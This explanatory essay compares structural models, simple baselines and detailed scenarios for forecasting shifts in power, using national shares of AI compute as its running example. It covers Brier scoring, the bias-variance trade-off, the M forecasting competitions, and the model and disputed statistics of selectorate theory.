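# Simple Structural Models and Detailed Scenarios in Forecasting AI and Power

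## What is a structural model, what is a scenario, and how is either one scored?

People who forecast politics tend to use either structural theories or scenarios. A structural theory is a causal account that explains outcomes from a few features of a system, such as the ratio of power between two states or the number of supporters a ruler needs, rather than from individual decisions. A scenario is a detailed, step-by-step account of how the future might unfold. Both methods are now used to describe how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might redistribute power, and they can lead to quite different expectations. Both have been in use for decades, so their records can help show which deserves more trust. Comparing those records requires a way to score them, and claims about power are unusually hard to score.

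### One question, three kinds of answer

Will a single country hold more than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2035? Computing power, or compute, here means the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

The quickest answer comes from a simple rule that needs no causal theory, such as "no change." Epoch AI, a group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If nothing changes, the answer for 2035 is yes.

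Another simple rule is "the trend continues", and its forecast depends on which years the forecaster uses to draw the trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share at about 70% in 2019 and 75% in 2025, while China's fell from 20% to 15%. Extending the American trend gives roughly 83% in 2035. But the same data put China's share at about 40% in early 2022, a peak that may partly reflect gaps in the data. A forecaster who drew a straight line from 2019 to that peak would have expected China to pass 50% in 2023.

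A structural model is a structural theory made precise enough to give a forecast. For compute, the theory might be that a country's share depends on whether it can make or buy the best chips. The main variables would then be how much the country's own chipmakers produce compared with the world leader, and whether export controls stop it from buying abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. So if the controls hold, the model's forecast is also yes. Unlike "no change", this forecast depends on the controls and would change if they ended. A rival theory, in which compute eventually spreads in proportion to economic size, gives a forecast of no, since no country accounts for half of world output.

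A scenario gives a path. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the numerical companion to a story about Europe and AI, bases its default path on announced data centres and bottlenecks in chipmaking. On that path, the United States has a little under 70% of global compute in 2031, China about 15% and Europe slightly more than 5%. In the story's epilogue, Europe changes course and triples its share to 15%, which would lower the American share by about nine percentage points. The United States keeps a majority on both paths, but both end four years before the question closes, so a reader who wants an answer for 2035 has to extend them with a simple rule.

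### Forecasting well and explaining well

Every method here except the theory of economic size gives the same answer, but for very different reasons. A forecast of "no change" can correctly predict that most governments will survive the year without explaining why they survive, so its success is not evidence for any particular theory of power. The theories covered later, about rulers' coalitions, the relative cost of attack and defense, and rising powers, each need their own evidence.

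A true theory may still forecast badly. Graefe, Green and Armstrong (2016) describe the usual election-forecasting models as a theory of voting combined with a set of structural variables. The dominant theory treats an election as a referendum on the government's performance. Lewis-Beck, Kenny and colleagues, in *Election forecasting*, call this the force of "fundamentals". Nobody can observe performance directly, so the modeller has to use a measurable substitute, such as economic growth. If growth is a poor measure of performance, the forecast may fail even though voters do judge governments on performance. *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) adds that even when a researcher knows the true causal relationship, a different formula using different data may predict better.

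According to *Tracking Forecasting Accuracy of Geopolitical Schools of Thought* (2024), a theorist's forecasting record is also weak evidence of whether the theory is true. A clean test would require other things to be equal, and in world politics they almost never are. The record is still useful because theorists advise governments, which need to know whose advice to discount.

Kenneth Waltz, the best-known structural theorist of international politics, accepted that a theory stops applying when the conditions it assumes change. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, he added that only a change *of* the system does this, while changes *within* it happen all the time. Statisticians have a related idea, the structural break, which is a change in how a system works that makes past relationships a poor guide. A structural break caused by AI would make the simple rules less reliable too,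 since "no change" and "the trend continues" both rely on the past.

### Power over whom, and measured how?

The compute question concerns power between states, but a forecast could equally be about power between governments and companies, or between rulers and citizens. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of AI supercomputing rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that five American firms owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Compute is a poor measure of power between rulers and citizens, for which one would look at coups, cancelled elections or the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. These kinds of power can shift in different directions at once, as when a country gains power relative to its rivals while its government loses power to its own companies.

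Most public claims about power do not specify any of this. "AI will concentrate power" has no date, no measure and no group that gains or loses, so hardly any event could count against it. Even the compute question needs more detail before anyone could settle it. "Hold" might mean that the chips are located in a country, that its firms own them or that its firms use them. Pilz and colleagues warn that a system's location does not establish who uses it, since customers rent many systems remotely. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates only ownership, and most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. The unit matters too. Europe 2031 puts China's present share at 11.5% when measured by electrical power and around 5% when measured by chip performance, because Chinese chips do less work per watt. Undeclared chips also make the total uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers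 had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Loose wording makes much of the historical record hard to score. A researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, studied the accuracy of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them. Some can be checked, such as a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, when the true figure was nearer 370. A 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is harder to check, because it is unclear how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. Few of the old forecasters stated how confident they were, and in most cases there was no baseline to compare the forecasts with.

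Vague wording about probability can mislead readers and make forecasts less accurate. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately thought that a landing by Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took the phrase as encouragement. Friedman, Baker and colleagues describe this episode in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* and estimate how much accuracy is lost through such wording. They rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to match the vaguer phrases that analysts use. With only two categories, in effect "likely" and "unlikely", the average error grew by 31%.

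### The Brier score

Once a forecaster has given a probability for a checkable event, scoring is simple. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain and right scores 0, one who is certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Friedman and colleagues give the example of a 60% forecast that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would lose office by the end of 2017. That forecast would score 0.16 if he lost office by then and 0.36 if he did not.

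The measure comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to state something other than what they believed. (His original version adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double the modern figure.) A line of algebra shows why it works. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is *q* but states *p*. The score to expect is

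*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. The second term remains even when the forecast is honest, and it is largest for events with a probability near 50%.

A raw score therefore means little unless one knows how hard the questions were. Forecasting that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years earns an excellent score but shows no ability. Meteorologists deal with this by measuring skill, which the World Meteorological Organization's Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research defines as accuracy relative to a reference forecast. The reference is usually chance, persistence (a forecast of no change), or climatology (the usual frequency of the weather in question).

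Other fields call the usual frequency the base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. Suppose one of ten countries has a coup in the coming year. Here is how four forecasts would score.

| Forecast | Squared error, country with the coup | Squared errors, other nine | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No change": 0% for every country | 1.00 | 0 | 0.10 |
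| Base rate: 10% for every country | 0.81 | 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Forecaster: 60% for the right country and for three wrong ones, 0% for the rest | 0.16 | 3 × 0.36 = 1.08 | 0.124 |
| The same four countries at 25% each, 0% for the rest | 0.5625 | 3 × 0.0625 = 0.1875 | 0.075 |

The forecaster in the third row named the country where the coup took place and would probably get credit for it in the press, but the forecast had a worse Brier score than either simple rule. The three false alarms added more error than the hit removed. Narrowing ten countries to four was still useful information, and the fourth row shows that putting 25% on each of the four would have given the best score in the table. The forecaster's 60% was too high, because four forecasts of 60% imply 2.4 coups and there was only one.

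A base rate does not have to be exactly right to be useful. If one country in ten has a coup, giving all ten the same probability scores better than forecasting "no change" when that probability is between 0 and 20%, and ties with it at 20%. Choosing the reference class is harder. The coup rate will differ between all countries since 1950, poor countries, and countries that had a coup recently. The choice is harder still for the compute question, because data on national shares of AI compute go back only a few years. A forecaster who turns to earlier technologies must decide which of them resemble AI compute.

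One year of results from ten countries also proves very little. If three of the four named countries had had coups, the bold forecaster would have scored 0.084 and the flat 10% would have scored 0.25. Friedman and colleagues point out that nobody can tell poor judgment from bad luck in a single probability, so they use 380 separate questions. The same problem applies to forecasts for 2035. Suppose a forecaster who uses "no change" gives a 95% chance that one country will hold most compute, and a scenario writer gives 70%. If it happens, they will score 0.0025 and 0.09, but that one result would hardly settle which method to prefer.

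A further precaution for models is the out-of-sample test, which scores a model on cases its builder did not use. With enough variables, anyone can find a formula that picks out the one country in ten that had a coup last year, but the same formula may not pick out next year's. Published claims about structural models often rest on how well the models fit the past, which is no substitute for testing their forecasts on new cases.

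Even where data are plentiful, forecasts can fail to beat a simple rule. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on business forecasting, cites a finding by Morlidge that half of the forecasts across several businesses did not improve on a forecast of "no change".

### Predicting and preparing

Scenario writers can fairly object that much of this misses their purpose. Shell, the oil company, has written scenarios since the 1970s and states that its 2026 set are not forecasts. They are meant to "stretch management" into considering events that may be only remotely possible. A scenario about an oil embargo that never happens may still lead a firm to find a second supplier, but a Brier score would count only the forecasting error.

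Meteorologists make the same distinction between a forecast's quality and its value. WMO's example of high quality and little value is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. In the opposite case, a model correctly forecasts isolated thunderstorms in a region but gets their locations wrong. The forecast scores badly on most standard measures but is still very useful to people who have to warn the public. Where a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, as with fog at an airport, it can even make sense to forecast the event too often.

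Scoring a scenario as a forecast therefore tests one of its uses. Testing the other would mean finding out whether people who worked through the scenario made better decisions than people who did not, and that evidence is much harder to collect. The defence is weaker when a scenario gives dates and numbers, as Europe 2031 does with China's 15% in 2031, because anyone can check those claims. It is also weaker when readers change their plans because they think a scenario is likely, since they are then using it as a forecast even if the front page says it is not one.

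## Why might a model with fewer variables forecast better?

Parsimony, the use of few variables and few assumptions, can improve a forecast's accuracy even when it means leaving out something that matters. It can do so for two unrelated reasons. First, the forecaster must estimate the effect of each extra variable in a model, and estimates from limited data contain errors. Second, each extra event in a scenario is one more thing that has to happen, which usually makes the scenario less probable.

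### The cost of an extra variable

A researcher forecasting how long rulers stay in office might use a small model with only one variable, the size of the ruler's coalition, or a large model that adds eight more, such as economic growth, the ruler's age and oil income. For either model, the researcher has to estimate a weight for each variable, plus a starting level, from past cases. The small model therefore has 2 numbers to estimate, or parameters, and the large one has 10.

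The forecasts will miss for three reasons. Noise is the variation that no model could foresee, such as a fatal accident. Bias is the error that comes from leaving out something relevant, and more data will not remove it. Estimation error arises because the weights come from a limited sample and partly reflect its accidents. For an ordinary regression model with *k* parameters and *n* past cases,

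expected squared error ≈ noise × (1 + *k*/*n*) + squared bias

The University of Toronto's *Some notes on bias-variance trade-off* (2010) derives the *k*/*n* term. In the simplest case, a forecaster estimates one number, the average of *n* past cases, and that average has an expected squared error of noise/*n*. Each further parameter adds about the same amount.

Suppose that all nine variables matter, so the large model has no bias, and that the small model's squared bias is 0.2 of the noise. With noise set to 1, the expected errors are:

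| Past cases | 2 parameters, some bias | 10 parameters, no bias |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.30 | 1.50 |
| 40 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 200 | 1.21 | 1.05 |

With 20 cases, the small model forecasts better even though the large one is true. The break-even point is the number of extra parameters divided by the relative squared bias, here 8/0.2 = 40 cases. If the noise variance doubled with the same bias, the break-even point would rise to 80. *To Explain or to Predict?* gives a more general condition, under which leaving variables out improves forecasts when the data are very noisy, when the omitted effects are small, when the variables are strongly correlated, and when the sample is small or the omitted variables have varied little.

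Checking how well each model fits past cases would not reveal the problem. The Toronto notes show that a model's error on the cases used to build it understates its error on new ones by about noise × 2*k*/*n*. With 20 past cases, the large model's error on those cases would be 0.50 and the small model's 1.10, so the large model would look more than twice as accurate even though it would do worse on new cases.

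Only a handful of great powers exist at any one time, and it can take decades for one to overtake another, so researchers probably have fewer than 40 separate cases for building a theory of such transitions. The argument for small models is weaker for coups or rulers' survival, where researchers can draw on thousands of country-years, although successive years in one country are not really separate cases.

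Having few cases also makes people with small models overconfident. In *Competing Models*, Montiel Olea, Ortoleva and colleagues (2019) imagine two forecasters who see the same five observations. One believes only one variable matters, and the other tries to weigh 100. Even if all 100 matter, the first forecaster will be more confident, because one weight is much easier to estimate than 100. So someone's confidence in a one-variable theory of world politics is poor evidence that it forecasts well.

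When data are noisy, a small model can forecast better even with thousands of cases. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, used survey data on 2,121 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine, to predict 484 outcomes at age 15. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome and compared the best one with a regression on one variable. For the median outcome, the best model explained only one percentage point more of the variation than the regression did. For 31% of outcomes, the regression did better.

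One of the larger gains was for height at 15. The winning model explained 62% of the variation, against 33% for the best single variable, the child's sex. When the researchers added one more variable by hand, the child's height at nine relative to other children, the two-variable model also explained 62%, matching the result of thousands of automated attempts. Cantrell and colleagues note that larger datasets and newer models, trained in advance on many other tables of data, may do better.

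### Ten steps at 80% each

Each uncertain event added to a scenario makes the whole scenario less probable, even with unlimited data. The chance that every event happens is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. Ten events at 80% each give 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. For the scenario to have a 50% chance, each event would need a probability of about 93%. People often find a scenario more convincing when it has more detail, even though adding detail can never make it more probable.

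The multiplication works only if each 80% is the chance of a step *given that the earlier steps have happened*. If ten events each have an 80% chance on their own and one common cause drives them all, the chance that all ten happen could be as high as 80%. A forecaster who multiplies them as if they were unrelated would be far too pessimistic. Underestimating the probability of each step has a similar effect, which grows with the number of steps. If the true figure for each of ten steps is 95% and the forecaster says 80%, the result is 11% instead of 60%.

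A scenario's ending can also be likely even when the full scenario is unlikely. Suppose a ten-step scenario has an 11% chance of coming true in full and ends with the United States still holding most of the world's AI compute in 2035. If the country has a 60% chance of keeping its majority when at least one step fails, its overall chance is 0.11 + 0.89 × 0.60, or about 64%. It is therefore a mistake to reject the forecast because the scenario is unlikely, or to accept it because the scenario is convincing.

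Structural models have fewer steps, but the probabilities of their assumptions still multiply. The chip-access model, for example, forecasts an American majority of compute only if export controls last. A forecaster who gives that a 70% chance, and the theory an 80% chance of being right, should give this reasoning only a 56% chance of holding.

Splitting a problem into parts can still help a forecaster. *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2014) describes three experiments in which people estimated uncertain quantities, such as how many pieces of mail the US Postal Service had handled in a year. Estimating the components separately and multiplying them cut the typical error by 36%, 50% and 67%. The components were factors of one quantity, and people presumably knew more about them than about the total. Adding an event to a scenario adds a new claim instead of splitting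 an existing one into parts.

### Green and Armstrong's review

*Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) collected 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods from 32 papers. In 81 of them, the simple method was more accurate or about as accurate. In the 25 papers that gave numbers, complex methods had 27% more error on average. Most of the comparisons (62) tested methods that extend a series of past values. Only 23 tested causal models, the group closest to structural models of politics, and the simple version did as well or better in 19 of those.

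Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand it, including how it represents prior knowledge and how its parts fit together. They explicitly exclude the number of variables from this definition, so their finding is not direct evidence for models with few variables. When they asked other researchers for contrary evidence, they set aside most of the studies they received, typically because those studies equated complexity with the number of variables.

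Some of the "simple" methods in the review therefore use many variables. Graefe took all 27 variables from nine models of US presidential elections and gave each the same weight. The combined model's error was 48% lower than the typical original model's and 29% lower than the best one's. This fits the formula, because *k* counts the parameters a forecaster estimates, and equal weights leave very few to estimate. Armstrong and colleagues advise forecasters to use all the important variables. Other comparisons favour few variables. In a study of television audiences for sporting events, which had 34 past cases, a regression on one variable had 37% less error than two larger regressions.

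Green and Armstrong were known advocates of simple methods. Armstrong had published a review favouring them in 1984, and the *Golden Rule* paper, which urges forecasters to be "conservative", reported that all 150 comparisons it found supported its advice. They made the 2015 ratings themselves and call them "crude" because the studies defined simplicity in different ways. They published the ratings and asked the researchers they cited to check the summaries; two of those researchers disagreed with the account of their study of neural networks. Green and Armstrong say they expected simple methods to do somewhat better but were astonished by the size of the gap. The direction of the result is easier to trust than the 27% figure, which depends on what they counted as simple and which studies they found.

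### The M competitions

The M competitions, named after the forecaster Spyros Makridakis, avoid part of this problem because entrants submit forecasts before they see the results. Green and Armstrong calculated that the simplest suitable methods had 34% less error than the more complex ones in the first competition, 27% less in the second, and only about 1% less in the third. They suggest the advantage shrank in the third because entrants had learned to use simple methods.

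More sophisticated methods gained a significant edge in the fourth competition, M4, which used 100,000 data series, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine. *The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that the winner, a hybrid of statistical methods and machine learning, was close to 10% more accurate than the benchmark, a combination of simple statistical forecasts. Twelve of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of mostly statistical approaches. All six entries that used only machine learning did worse than the benchmark, and only one of them beat a version of the "no change" forecast.

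Machine learning won outright in the fifth competition, M5, in which teams forecast Walmart's sales for the next 28 days. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) report in *The M5 Accuracy competition* that the winner, a South Korean undergraduate, had 22.4% less error than the best simple benchmark, exponential smoothing, which gives recent sales the most weight. The winning entry averaged six machine-learning models for each product in each store. The top 50 teams all beat the benchmark by more than 14%. Alroomi, Karamatzanis and Nikolopoulos (2022) contrast later winners such as these with Green and Armstrong's claim that "complexity harms accuracy".

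Complex methods generally did much worse. Of 5,507 teams, only 415 (7.5%) beat the simple benchmark, and fewer than half beat a forecast of "no change". Another 257 teams had submitted a forecast that would have beaten the benchmark but chose a different one as their final entry. Makridakis and colleagues think that misleading results in the teams' own tests probably led them to choose wrongly. A flexible method gives its user more chances to pick the wrong version, and this made the average team's forecasts worse.

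The winners also had plenty of data, unlike anyone who forecasts national shares of AI compute. Walmart supplied 1,913 days of sales for 30,490 combinations of product and store, or up to 58 million daily figures. Almost all of the top 50 methods learned from many series at once, and the best also used prices, promotions and special events, which a method based only on past sales would miss. The top 50 teams had on average 40% less error than the benchmark for Walmart's total sales, but only about 3% less for individual products, where the data were noisiest.

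### When larger models win

Some recent research on stock returns finds that forecasts can keep improving after a model has more parameters than there are past cases, a situation the formula above does not cover. Once a model can fit the past perfectly in many ways, the usual procedure picks the solution with the smallest weights, which keeps its forecasts cautious. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes this line of work, known as the "virtue of complexity". Its proponents recommend the largest model that a forecaster can compute.

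The claim is in dispute. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) cites papers such as *Seemingly virtuous complexity in return prediction* and *The limited virtue of complexity in a noisy world*. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) finds some merit on both sides. It compares a model that uses every available variable with one that searches the same variables and keeps only a few. When the list of candidates is long enough, the selective model earns a higher return for its risk. The gain comes from considering a great many variables and then using few of them, which a theorist with only a dozen wars to study cannot do.

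Outside finance, the evidence is also mixed. In *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025), all but one of the sophisticated models beat the simplest regression, and the three best used more variables than the others. *Simple Models in Complex Worlds* proves that a preference for simpler models slows learning in some situations.

### Few cases, noisy data and a stable system

A model with fewer variables tends to forecast better when there are few cases, the data are noisy and the system is stable. World politics usually meets the first two conditions, but its stability is harder to judge. Stability matters because leaving out a variable adds little error only while that variable hardly changes. A theory of how rulers survive can leave out the number of people needed to run an army or a police force as long as every ruler needs a great many. If AI made that number differ widely between countries,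 the bias from leaving it out would grow, and past data would not have revealed the problem.

Change can also hurt large models, because they need long histories and old cases may no longer apply. Capponi and colleagues add a term to the forecasting error for how far conditions have drifted since the data were collected. They tested this on 17 portfolios of American industries between 1990 and 2016. In the 1990 recession, models trained on medium or long histories did worse than a forecast of zero return, while a method that chose model size and history length together did slightly better than that forecast. When conditions shift, a small model re-estimated from recent cases may therefore be the best available, while the same model with its old weights could be badly wrong. Re-estimating a theory of great powers would be difficult, since a few recent years contain almost no new cases.

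## What does selectorate theory predict, and how has it fared?

Selectorate theory uses two numbers to try to explain how governments behave. One is the size of the selectorate (S), the people who have a say in choosing the leader. The other is the size of the winning coalition (W), the smallest part of the selectorate whose support keeps the leader in power. In a mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the voting rules determine W. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members, and the winning coalition a small group of senior officials and generals.

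Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out the theory at length in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). From W and S they derived predictions about corruption, economic growth, public health, war and how long leaders last. Few theories of politics explain so much with so few variables, which makes this one a good test of whether simplicity helps in practice as well as in statistical theory.

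### How a leader divides the budget

Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues published the formal model in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (2002), a year before the book. In each period, a leader has revenue R to spend on public goods, which benefit everyone (the rule of law, national security), or on private rewards, which go only to supporters (monopolies, bribes, government jobs). The leader keeps whatever is left.

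Suppose $1,000 would pay for a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. A leader who needs ten supporters can offer them $100 each instead, and they will prefer the money. A leader who needs 100 supporters can offer only $10 each, and they will prefer the public good. With 50 supporters, the two options are worth the same to each supporter.

In practice supporters want some of both. Let a supporter's utility be √x + √g, where x is the amount of public goods and g is the supporter's private reward. The square roots mean that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Public goods cost p per unit, and the leader must pay g to every member of the coalition, so total spending is px + Wg. To please supporters at the lowest cost, the leader spends until the last dollar does them equal good either way:

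1/(2p√x) = 1/(2W√g)

This gives Wg = (p/W) × px, so private spending is p/W times public spending, and the share of spending that goes to public goods is

W/(W + p)

With p = 100, that share is 9% for a coalition of 10, 50% for a coalition of 100 and 91% for a coalition of 1,000. The calculation doesn't include the leader's character, so a kind ruler and a cruel one with the same W face the same prices.

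This version simplifies the 2002 model, which allows any utility with diminishing returns. Other utilities change the exact formula, but public goods still grow relative to private rewards as W rises. This version also holds revenue fixed. The book's budget, as restated in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024), includes extra income that depends on population size and the amount of public goods, so a leader's spending choices affect how much there is to spend.

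### Why supporters stay loyal

W/(W + p) gives the mix of spending but not the total, which depends on how much a rival can offer. A challenger can promise to spend all of R on anyone who helps to overthrow the leader. But once in power, he will rebuild the coalition from the people he trusts most, and defectors cannot know in advance whether they will be included. In the model, each has a W/S chance. The current leader has already picked her favourites, so she can promise them future rewards with certainty and pay them less today.

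A supporter is just willing to stay when

v(m)/(1 − δ) = v(R) + [δ/(1 − δ)] × [(W/S) × v(m) + (1 − W/S) × u(m)]

Here m is what the leader spends, v is the utility of someone inside the coalition, u is the utility of someone outside it who gets only the public goods, and δ is the weight that supporters give to the next period compared with this one. The left side is the value of staying. The right side is one period of the challenger's generosity, followed by a gamble on keeping a place. For the square-root supporter, v(m) = √(m/W + m/p), and u(m) is v(m) times W/(W + p). With p = 100 and δ = 0.5, the condition gives these results:

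| Coalition (W) | Selectorate (S) | Defector's chance of keeping a place | Share of revenue the leader must spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 28% |
| 10 | 20 | 50% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% | 91% |

The leader in the first row can keep 72% of the country's revenue. A larger selectorate helps a leader with ten supporters far more than one with 1,000, because members of a large coalition lose little if they are dropped, as most of the benefits are public. Supporters receive less when they are more patient. If δ is 0.9, the leader in the first row needs to spend only about 1% of revenue, since supporters who care about the future have more to lose by backing a rival.

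The famous prediction that leaders with a small W and a large S should last longest does not follow from these equations alone. In the model, the leader always survives, so it doesn't predict who will fall or when. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say that they can only "speculate" about tenure. They reach the prediction by adding an assumption, which may well be right, that leftover money helps a leader buy support in a crisis.

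### The dispute over the original statistics

Testing the theory requires a value of W and S for every country and year, but nobody has a list of each ruler's essential supporters. The 2003 book used substitutes, which *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid* (Bormann, Eichenauer and Hug, 2016) describes. A country's W starts at zero and gains 0.25 for each of four conditions it meets: the regime is not military, the chief executive did not inherit the post or win it in a rigged and unopposed election, recruitment to the post is open, and the party system is competitive. S comes from a measure of how the country selects its legislature and has only three possible values. In 1,513 of 12,459 observations, W is larger than S, which is impossible by definition.

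Those four conditions also come close to describing a democracy, and the resulting W has a correlation of 0.8 with a standard democracy score. The book therefore had to show that W explains something democracy does not, and it reported that W still had explanatory power after controlling for democracy.

Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found that *The Logic of Political Survival* had not controlled for democracy. The book first used W and S to predict each country's democracy score, then replaced the score in the main regression with the residual, the part that W and S failed to predict. Because the residual is uncorrelated with W, the regression attributes to W everything that W and democracy have in common. Clarke and Stone prove that the estimated effect of W is exactly the same as it would be after omitting democracy, an error called omitted-variable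 bias.

The book's regression on national savings shows how much difference using residuals can make. It used them for both democracy and national income, and gave W an effect on savings of +12.64, as the theory would suggest. The bias from each variable is the amount by which it rises with W, multiplied by its own effect on savings. This is 3.69 × 6.24, or about +23.0, for income and 1.01 × −7.74, or about −7.8, for democracy. Subtracting the total of 15.2 leaves an effect of −2.58, which has the wrong sign and is not statistically significant.

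Clarke and Stone re-estimated 70 such effects from the book's two core chapters. Twenty-eight lost statistical significance, and another five became significant in the opposite direction. The faulty method had exaggerated 64 of the 70. The book had estimated that moving from the smallest to the largest coalition added 13.5 years of life expectancy, more than four times the corrected figure. Government spending, which should rise with W under the theory, fell instead. When they used a different measure of W/S, from the political scientist Bingham Powell, two results supported the theory, 17 were insignificant and ten went against it.

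The theory's creators replied in the same issue of the journal with *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues 2008). They accepted the criticism of the residuals but not the conclusion, and ran new tests without residuals, controlling for the elements of democracy other than W. W had the predicted effect, and it was statistically significant, on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. For 25 of the 31, W explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did.

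The two sides asked slightly different questions. Clarke and Stone held the whole democracy score constant, which leaves W only the variation that the score misses. Morrow and colleagues treated W as one component of democracy and compared it with the rest. Their test is fairer to the theory if a large coalition is what makes democracies behave as they do, while Clarke and Stone's is fairer if W is just a rough measure of democracy. Because W is a five-point scale built from democracy data, it can do little to settle which is true. It also can't test the argument about loyalty separately, because W and W/S have a correlation of 0.99 in the book's data.

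Both sides fitted regressions to past data, and neither forecast new cases. A variable that only stands in for democracy can still forecast literacy or corruption, so the dispute matters to a forecaster only when W and democracy diverge. For example, if a dictator widens the ruling circle without holding free elections, selectorate theory predicts more public goods, while a theory based on elections may not.

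Ryan Kennedy's *Survival and Accountability* (2009) focuses on whether W, or W/S, is related to how long leaders last, according to the course notes *Selectorate theory*. Hanson and Gallagher's *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance* (2012) cites Kennedy's work and Clarke and Stone's as reasons to distrust the book's statistics, in Kennedy's case because W and S are so hard to measure.

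### Small coalitions with opposite results

Hanson and Gallagher compared six East Asian regimes qualitatively. Taiwan after 1949, South Korea after 1961, China after 1978 and Vietnam after 1986 all combined authoritarian government with a private sector and foreign trade. Mao's China and North Korea nationalised almost everything. All six had small coalitions, and South Korea's was arguably no larger than North Korea's. South Korea nevertheless grew rich, while the North began a long decline in the late 1970s that led to famine. China and Vietnam changed economic course without W or S changing in size.

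Hanson and Gallagher attribute the difference to who belonged to each coalition and what those people wanted. In Taiwan and South Korea, rulers allied with business. The theory treats supporters as interchangeable, so it leaves this out. It also counts political freedom as a public good alongside schools and clinics, so it doesn't account for regimes that build schools while jailing their critics, as several of these did.

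Six regimes from one region cannot show how often the theory fails, and its creators claimed only to describe the central tendencies of politics, so it could be right on average and still be wrong about Korea. But someone who used W alone in 1961 would have had to give both Koreas much the same economic forecast, and the gap between their economies became one of the largest in the world. Leaving out the coalition's preferences creates a bias, as the previous section defined it, and in this region the bias was very large.

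Autocracies raise a more basic difficulty. Gallagher and Hanson (2015), in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, question whether S and W are useful concepts where formal rules for replacing a leader do not exist or do not matter. The constitution may have a party congress elect the leader, while in practice five generals make the choice. An observer can then identify the winning coalition only by guessing who could remove the leader, and that guess is close to being the forecast itself.

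### Do the predictions follow from the assumptions?

In *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, Arena and Nicoletti (2014) make a purely theoretical argument that the theory's core assumptions do not clearly imply two of its best-known predictions: that leaders with large coalitions will rely on public goods, and that democracies will avoid fighting each other. In their view, these predictions depend on a few modelling choices that the assumptions do not justify. In simpler models that they consider more appropriate, leaders of inclusive regimes may instead turn to club goods, which a group shares and outsiders cannot use.

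The square-root example shows how this could happen. Suppose the leader of a coalition of 1,000 can build roads across the whole country for 100 per unit, or only in supporters' districts for 60. Supporters get the same benefit from either. The leader will choose the cheaper roads, and people outside the coalition will get nothing, even though W is large. The original result holds partly because the model includes only two kinds of goods.

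If Arena and Nicoletti are right, the 28 successes out of 31 are weaker evidence for the theory than they seem, because its assumptions could be true and its predictions false, or the reverse. They propose a revised theory that still emphasises W. Other researchers doubt even the direction of W's effect. *Can't Coalesce, Can't Constrain* argues that a dictator is constrained only when sharing power with a few people, because large groups find it hard to act together.

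Some support has come from outside the original team. Anderson and Souva (2010), in *The Accountability Effects of Political Institutions and Capitalism on Interstate Conflict*, tested the idea that accountable leaders start disputes selectively, when they are likely to win. Their test, which also used past disputes, found no such pattern for capitalist states but robust support for selectorate theory's predictions about states with large coalitions.

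### Newer measures of coalition size

Much of the argument depends on a crude measure of W, so several groups have built better ones. Bormann and colleagues use the population shares of ethnic groups. S is the share of the population outside the groups that face political discrimination, and W is the combined share of the groups represented in the executive. This gives a continuous scale on which W can never exceed S. They repeated earlier studies claiming that regimes with small coalitions receive more foreign aid, and concluded that their measures are a valid alternative. But the measure assumes that politics follows ethnic lines, so a dictator whose ministers all come from an ethnic group with 90% of the population would have a W of 90%.

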